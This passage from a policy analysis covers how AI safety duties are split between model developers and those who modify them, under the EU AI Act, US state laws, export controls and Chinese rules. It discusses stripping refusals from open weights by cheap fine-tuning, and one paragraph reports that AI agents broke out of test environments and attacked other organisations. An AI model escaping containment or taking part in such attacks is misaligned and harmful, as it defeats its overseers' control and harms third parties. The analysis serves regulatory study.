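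Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. The fall is small in this example, but with the same numbers, a floor of 0.38 would also lead the developer to invest nothing, reducing safety to 0.38. In their own worked case, the companies renegotiate after the regulator announces the 0.49 floor. The developer takes about 88% of the revenue, and safety again ends at 0.49.

They prove that whenever both companies in a game of this form receive some of the revenue, some floor for the specialist, set below the unregulated safety level, will backfire by making the product less safe than it would be with no rule. If the floor is only just below the unregulated level, the developer gives up very little revenue by letting safety fall to it, and saves much or all of what it was spending on safety. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue.

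The table compares five sets of rules, with revenue always split evenly. Laufer and colleagues work out the first and last rows, and the others follow from their formulas.

| Floor | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
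| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With floors for both companies, safety doubles and both payoffs rise from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies wouldn't reach this result on their own. If the developer voluntarily invested 0.5, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer would end up with 0.125, less than its original 0.1875. Each company would invest more if it were sure the other would too, and a rule for both provides that assurance. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue, some pair of floors slightly above the unregulated levels makes both companies better off. They suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

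A floor for the developer alone also raises safety, and Laufer and colleagues found in a June 2025 revision that such a rule never backfires. But the developer then pays for an improvement that benefits the specialist most. A high floor for the specialist alone can also bring safety to 1, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of the market. The game's results therefore support duties on both companies, and they count most clearly against weak rules that apply only downstream.

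The revision also covers a version where the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues checked 105,651 combinations of floors and again found that some backfired and some benefited both companies.

Laufer compares the problem to food safety in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but placed no duties on their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) says rules are likely to work better the more precisely policymakers identify a harm and the party best placed to prevent it. But Laufer thinks looking for a single best-placed party is a mistake, because a rule for one company changes what the others do. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*,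 similarly advise policymakers to use constraints across the whole chain.

The game models companies that earn more when their product is safer. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 earns nothing from its safety and will ignore any safety floor. In the game, the specialist can only add safety, but real fine-tuning often weakens it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, especially for open weights, and leave it for later research. Their results are therefore most relevant to products such as medical software, where both companies have customers and a regulator can inspect both. A rule for the final holder is almost impossible to enforce against attackers, so more depends on the developer and any company that hosts the model.

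### Harms that only the deployer can see

Whether an AI model's output does harm often depends on circumstances that its developer never learns about. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of persuasive writing, which can help a company prepare internal messages or help a propagandist spread disinformation. An edited photograph of a person may be art or harassment, depending on whether the person agreed to it.

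*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, by the software trade group BSA, proposes dividing duties among developers, integrators (which build models into applications) and deployers. BSA argues that a developer can describe how it designed and trained a model but usually doesn't know how others use it. An integrator knows what it changed, and a deployer can review the outputs, receive complaints and decide where people should supervise the system. BSA compares this division to privacy law, which separates companies that decide how and why to use personal data from those that process it on their instructions.

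BSA's approach works well for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, because the bank knows its applicants and the developer doesn't. It is also compatible with strict duties for developers, since BSA accepts that developers know most about how they built their models. But it divides duties among legitimate companies, so it offers little protection against a criminal group with a downloaded model.

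A useful test is whether good behaviour by every deployer would prevent the harm. If every hospital checked an AI model's summaries against patient records, most mistakes in the summaries would never reach a patient. But those checks would not stop someone else from using the same model to write ransomware.

Even careful deployers need the developer's help. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warns that some small companies lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk in the products they sell. It calls for regulators to make companies pass important information along the chain, and to give deployers a way to report problems to whoever can fix them. This is especially important in the UK, which relies mainly on separate regulators for each industry. A medical regulator can question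 a hospital about its AI system, but the hospital may not know how the developer trained the underlying model.

A developer can't learn everything before release either. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* acknowledges that dangerous capabilities may emerge only after people start using a model, and cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users. Anderljung and colleagues would therefore require developers to keep watching for new information after release and to repeat their risk assessments when necessary. But once the weights are public, a developer can do little with a new assessment except warn defenders.

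### Rules that only large companies can afford

Safety duties can protect large developers from competition, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. If testing and audits cost $5 million, they add 1% to a $500 million training budget and 50% to a $10 million one. Brown notes that the cost of training already limits how many companies can compete. Several people who proposed frontier regulation in 2023 worked for companies that could easily afford to comply. That is a reason to examine their proposals carefully, though it doesn't show they were wrong.

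Governments can reduce the problem by exempting smaller models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained using a very large amount of computation, perhaps 10²⁶ operations, which would have exempted nearly every start-up and university. They recognised that computation is an imperfect measure, because better data and methods can produce a very capable model with less of it. Distillation can do the same. A threshold based on tested capabilities would cover such a model, but its developer would first have to pay for the tests.

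Leaving developers unregulated can favour large companies too. Gebru and colleagues point out that the developers of general-purpose models include some of the world's richest companies, while the businesses that build on their models are often much smaller. If only those businesses have legal duties, the developer collects revenue from their products and leaves the businesses to deal with any flaws.

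This objection is stronger against licensing than against testing, because licensing lets a government decide who may compete. Anderljung and colleagues included licensing as an option but warned about overregulation. A duty to run certain tests and let outsiders check them would leave the market open to anyone who could meet the standard.

### Knowledge that honest users lose

Anderljung and colleagues accept that nearly all attempts to stop misuse also hinder good uses. Removing dual-use knowledge from training data is one example, and legal duties could encourage it. A developer that faces a large fine for releasing something dangerous but no penalty for withholding something useful will probably remove too much.

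Instead of requiring removal, the law can require a developer to find out what its model can do and set access accordingly, which leaves room for vetted users. This is less helpful to researchers who need the weights themselves. Anderljung and colleagues call publishing models an important public good, and compare a temporary restriction to security researchers keeping a newly found flaw secret until the maker fixes it. The comparison works better for hacking than for biology, where a restriction might have to last indefinitely and the burden on honest researchers would keep growing.

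### Developers in other countries

Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3 a few weeks after the US government made Anthropic restrict its newest models in June 2026. Critics of regulation can fairly say that strict rules in one country may hold back its own companies while people download a foreign model instead. The ten-developer calculation supports this point, because a rule that binds six of the ten leaves four free to publish.

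*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the conclusion that countries should therefore drop their safety rules. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes more secure by giving up oversight to win the AI race, and argues that a race without safeguards endangers every country, including the winner. This is a good answer to people who want to deregulate for security, but a foreign developer can still publish a dangerous model. Solving that problem would take international agreement or similar rules in the main AI-producing countries. The voluntary precautions that Z.ai and Moonshot took did little to limit what attackers could do with their models.

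A national rule can still be useful if it covers the developers that reach new capabilities first. If those developers had to test for such capabilities and promptly warn defenders, defenders would have most of the capability lag to prepare, even if no foreign developer followed the rule.

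## What laws require of developers and of those who modify models

Most of the developers that reach new capabilities first are American, but the EU has the most detailed rules for them. Its AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The United States has a few state laws and otherwise relies on voluntary arrangements and export controls. China's main rules cover AI services offered to the public in China, and contain little about weights that Chinese developers publish for the world.

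### Developers' duties under the AI Act

The Act calls the party that puts a model on the market under its own name the "provider", and this is usually the developer. Under the main test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* compares this threshold with the computation needed to train a model with about a billion weights on a large dataset.

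Publishing weights counts as putting a model on the market. In an example from the European Commission (2025), a developer that uploads its model to another company's site is the provider, not the site. A developer can avoid this role by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider, although it may know little about how the developer trained the model. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues objected to a similar kind of disclaimer in 2023.

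Every provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. None of these basic duties requires the provider to find out whether its model could help with a cyberattack.

That duty applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure Anderljung and colleagues suggested for frontier regulation. The Commission can also add equally capable models trained with fewer operations. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, including theft of weights.

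A provider may argue that its model is less capable than the computation suggests, but not that its safeguards make the model safe enough to leave the group. The rule makes sense for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals.

The Act also has rules for companies that build or deploy AI systems for high-risk purposes such as hiring. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the EU postponed these rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. For now, developers of general-purpose models have the heavier enforceable duties.

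### What the open-source exemption leaves out

Developers of some open models don't have to keep the technical documentation, prepare information for companies downstream or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The European Commission reasons that outsiders can already get much of the documentation's information from the published weights and instructions, but can learn little about the training data from them.

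The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer doesn't charge for access. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A developer may verify users' identities for security, and forbid uses that would seriously endanger the public, without losing the exemption.

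No model with systemic risk qualifies. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties to test the model and reduce its risks as one that sells access through an API, but it can do much less about risks it discovers after publication.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into specific commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. If a company signs, the Commission focuses on whether it keeps its commitments, and may count them in its favour when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies some other way, and will probably get more questions from the Commission.

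The safety chapter partly addresses what happens downstream. Signatories agree to use safeguards that withstand deliberate attack, including hostile fine-tuning, and to consider how they will release the model. The chapter's examples include filtering the training data, giving vetted users access first and initially withholding the weights. Signatories also write a report for regulators on each model's risks before putting the model on the market.

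Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but no Chinese developer. The AI Act still applies to developers that did not sign, but the Commission has to work out for itself how they comply. Some of them publish the weights of highly capable models.

### Enforcement so far

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate a model before its release. A recall would work well for a model served through an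 API, but it would not remove downloaded copies of published weights.

Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the guidelines, a model still counts as the same model after its original developer modifies it, so a new version built on an old base may also have until August 2027.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had only 36 staff in its evaluation unit days before its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for downstream companies, which can now complain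 if a developer's documentation is inadequate.

The first serious case concerns incidents that happened before release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, 高 reports. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this request as the first test of the rules. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

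By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or January. Whether the Act covers the attacks depends largely on how far its research exemption extends. Legal experts question whether it covers them because they happened during testing, but people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the attacks could count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption applies, a developer's most dangerous model could attack other companies during a test without the developer breaching these rules.

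According to an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, another weakness is that the strictest duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results. With 36 evaluators, the EU could check only a few models thoroughly.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who substantially changes a model may become the provider of the changed version. The Act does not define how much change is enough, but under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will become providers only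 in exceptional circumstances.

A modifier that crosses the line has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new version has it too, and the modifier takes on the full duties to test it and reduce the risks. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen what such a large change would do. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the rule does not apply to the original developer, whose own fine-tuning never creates a new model in this sense.

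The rule is designed for companies like Cursor, which built Composer 2 on a Kimi base model. According to a Cursor executive's figures, the company's own training used about three times as much computation as the base model's, or nine times the threshold. It makes sense to treat a company that does this much training as a developer.

The rule is much less useful against people who make a model dangerous, because that can take very little computation. The computation needed to train a model is roughly

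6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of weights unchanged, so a modifier reaches a third of the original computation by training on a third as many tokens. The models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on 550 billion tokens, which puts the threshold at about 183 billion. The largest attack in that study, which tried to restore the missing biological knowledge, used 305 million. The threshold is therefore about 600 times higher than the attack:

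(550 billion ÷ 3) ÷ 305 million ≈ 601.

The $136 attack would have to cost about $82,000, at the same price per token, before the attacker became a provider. These models used about 2.3 × 10²² operations and are too small to count as general-purpose under the guidelines, so the example illustrates only the ratio. Removing a model's refusals can take far less training than this attack did.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem. The draft guidelines set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. That is about a thousand times lower than the final rule's threshold for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. But the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the draft threshold would not have covered it either. A threshold low enough to cover the attack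 would also cover a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts.

The Commission made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed line would treat modifiers of large models more harshly. The relative threshold fairly compares how much work modifiers have done, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting model is. It also doesn't count changes that involve no training, such as giving a model new tools. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today and says it may revise its approach.

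### California and New York

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. Fine-tuning below either threshold would have produced a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

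The bill's threshold was close to the EU's, since 3 × 10²⁵ is nearly a third of 10²⁶. But SB 1047 explicitly made the original developer responsible for smaller changes. Many supporters of open models objected because a developer can't supervise strangers who download its weights. One of the bill's most controversial requirements, that developers be able to shut a model down, applied only to copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

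SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mostly requires disclosure. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by its release. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

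Under SB 53, a developer that announces a weak plan and follows it has broadly complied. The state can't stop it from publishing dangerous weights, although the public can see what it promised. Computation used for fine-tuning counts towards the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a company is a frontier developer only if it uses or intends to use that much computation itself. The law therefore leaves out nearly everyone who modifies another developer's model.

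The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This was one of the few attempts by lawmakers to regulate capabilities that spread through distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought it closer to SB 53. From January 2027, it will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

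### Federal orders and export controls

The federal government has no comparable law. An executive order of June 2026 set out a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any such requirement. OpenAI, for example, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

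The government had also shown that it could act without a company's consent. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government cited national security and ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using them. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

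The order worked only because Anthropic had not published the weights. The power to order a model withdrawn therefore most affects the developers that have kept the most control over their models. The power is also blunt, because Anthropic's customers, including the defenders who used Mythos 5, lost access for almost three weeks.

Congress was still considering bills in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. A court that must wait until a catastrophe is imminent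 could probably still stop an API release, but it may be too late to stop the spread of published weights.

The government has gone further in controlling chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre outside China that rents Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, which is widely used for AI training, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips.

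The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

This rule acts earlier than any of the others, before a developer has trained a model. It could slow independent rediscovery, but it doesn't require anyone to make a model safer and can't affect weights that Moonshot or Z.ai has already published. The rule also formally removed an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The Trump administration had never enforced that category, which had not covered published weights.

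### China's rules for published weights

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. Operators of services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. They are also responsible for illegal content. The rules don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

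If Moonshot runs a chatbot for Chinese users, it therefore has to satisfy regulators before launch. But if it uploads the same model's weights to an American website, the Measures don't require it to test first whether the model can write exploits or what it will do once someone removes its refusals. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, warns that flaws in open models can spread to whatever people build on them, but it is advisory. Z.ai described its two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 as its own decision.

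### Before release or after harm

| Rule | Who has the duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers and very large modifiers | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks | Report incidents; the Commission can order a recall or impose fines |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | Report incidents |
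| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety plan | Report incidents within 72 hours |
| June 2026 executive order | Developers that volunteer | Give the government early access | None |
| Order of 12 June 2026 | Anthropic | None | Cut off foreign nationals |
| November 2026 chip rule | Chip sellers and data centres | Get a licence, usually before any training starts | None for finished models |
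| China's Interim Measures | Companies serving the Chinese public | Security assessment and registration for some services | Remove illegal content |
| Tort law | Anyone whose carelessness causes harm | None | Pay compensation |

Tort law is the general law that lets people sue for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. The risk of being sued may make developers more careful, but courts normally get involved only after someone has been hurt.

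Neither the EU nor any American law in the table formally requires a developer to get official approval before publishing weights. The EU comes closest to controlling publication, since it requires testing and can act against a developer that ignores the results. The American state laws rely on the developer's reputation and on fines that the largest companies could easily afford.

### Three ways to deal with modifiers

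Williams and colleagues compare what the EU and the UK could do about people who modify models. A government could rely only on guidance and existing liability law, require the original developer to prepare for modifications, or regulate modifiers directly. They consider these options compatible and recommend combining them.

Guidance is the quickest option because it needs no new law. It could advise modifiers to choose models that come with proper documentation, update that documentation, and test again after any change that might add risk. It could also encourage developers to say which modifications are dangerous and to supply suitable tests. A hospital that fine-tunes a model would probably welcome this guidance, but nobody can enforce it, and someone who sells a model for writing ransomware will ignore it.

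A government could support the guidance by clarifying how tort law applies to modifiers. Courts can deal with dangers that no rule anticipated, but a victim has to show that the modifier was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Williams and colleagues point out that victims know much less than developers about how a model works.

Duties on original developers apply to far fewer companies than duties on everyone who modifies a model. The law could require developers to test what their models can do after likely modifications and to leave a safety margin for those changes. Developers that sell fine-tuning could also have to check who their customers are, watch for training on weapons data and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. EU law already places similar duties on sellers of chemicals used to make explosives, who must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report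 suspicious purchases.

Enforcement is difficult here because the regulator can act only against the developer, even when a modifier is at fault. A company might exploit this by setting up a subsidiary to do training that the parent is forbidden to do. Strict duties could also lead developers to forbid useful modifications or keep customers' records longer than necessary. A developer of open weights can't monitor modifiers, but it can test the effects of possible modifications before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A law could require such tests.

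Regulating modifiers directly would let authorities act against whoever made a dangerous change. Modifiers might have to register, test their versions, restore damaged safeguards and report incidents. Aviation has a similar system, in which a company that alters a certified aircraft needs a supplementary certificate covering both the new part and the change's effect on the whole aircraft.

But there are far more altered models than altered aircraft. In 2026, people were adding about 200 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen to Hugging Face each day. If a regulator spent one hour on each, this one family would occupy 25 full-time staff, more than two-thirds of the EU's evaluation unit. Many modifiers are individuals who may not know the rules exist, and the people most likely to register are the least likely to cause harm. Small companies might stop modifying models because they can't afford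 to comply.

Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance now and requiring developers to consider modifications when following whatever safety rules apply to them. Governments should meanwhile record which harms involve modified models, and regulate some modifiers directly if the other measures prove inadequate. They suggest that a modifier should have duties only if the original model is already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or has other reasons to think the result could be unacceptably dangerous. Such reasons include a warning from the developer or a large amount of added training.

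Such a modifier would have to register and show either that its version is still acceptably safe or that it has dealt with the added risk. Williams and colleagues would consider exempting people who remove the safeguards from a model that its developer has shown to be safe without them. This would reward developers for doing worst-case tests and spare people who modify harmless models.

This proposal would cover the deliberate removal of a regulated model's safeguards however little computation it took, a case the EU's one-third rule misses. A regulator would still have to find the person who removed them, who may have uploaded the model anonymously from another country. The site hosting the altered model is much easier to find, but the Commission's guidelines do not treat it as a provider, and Williams and colleagues leave its duties to further research.
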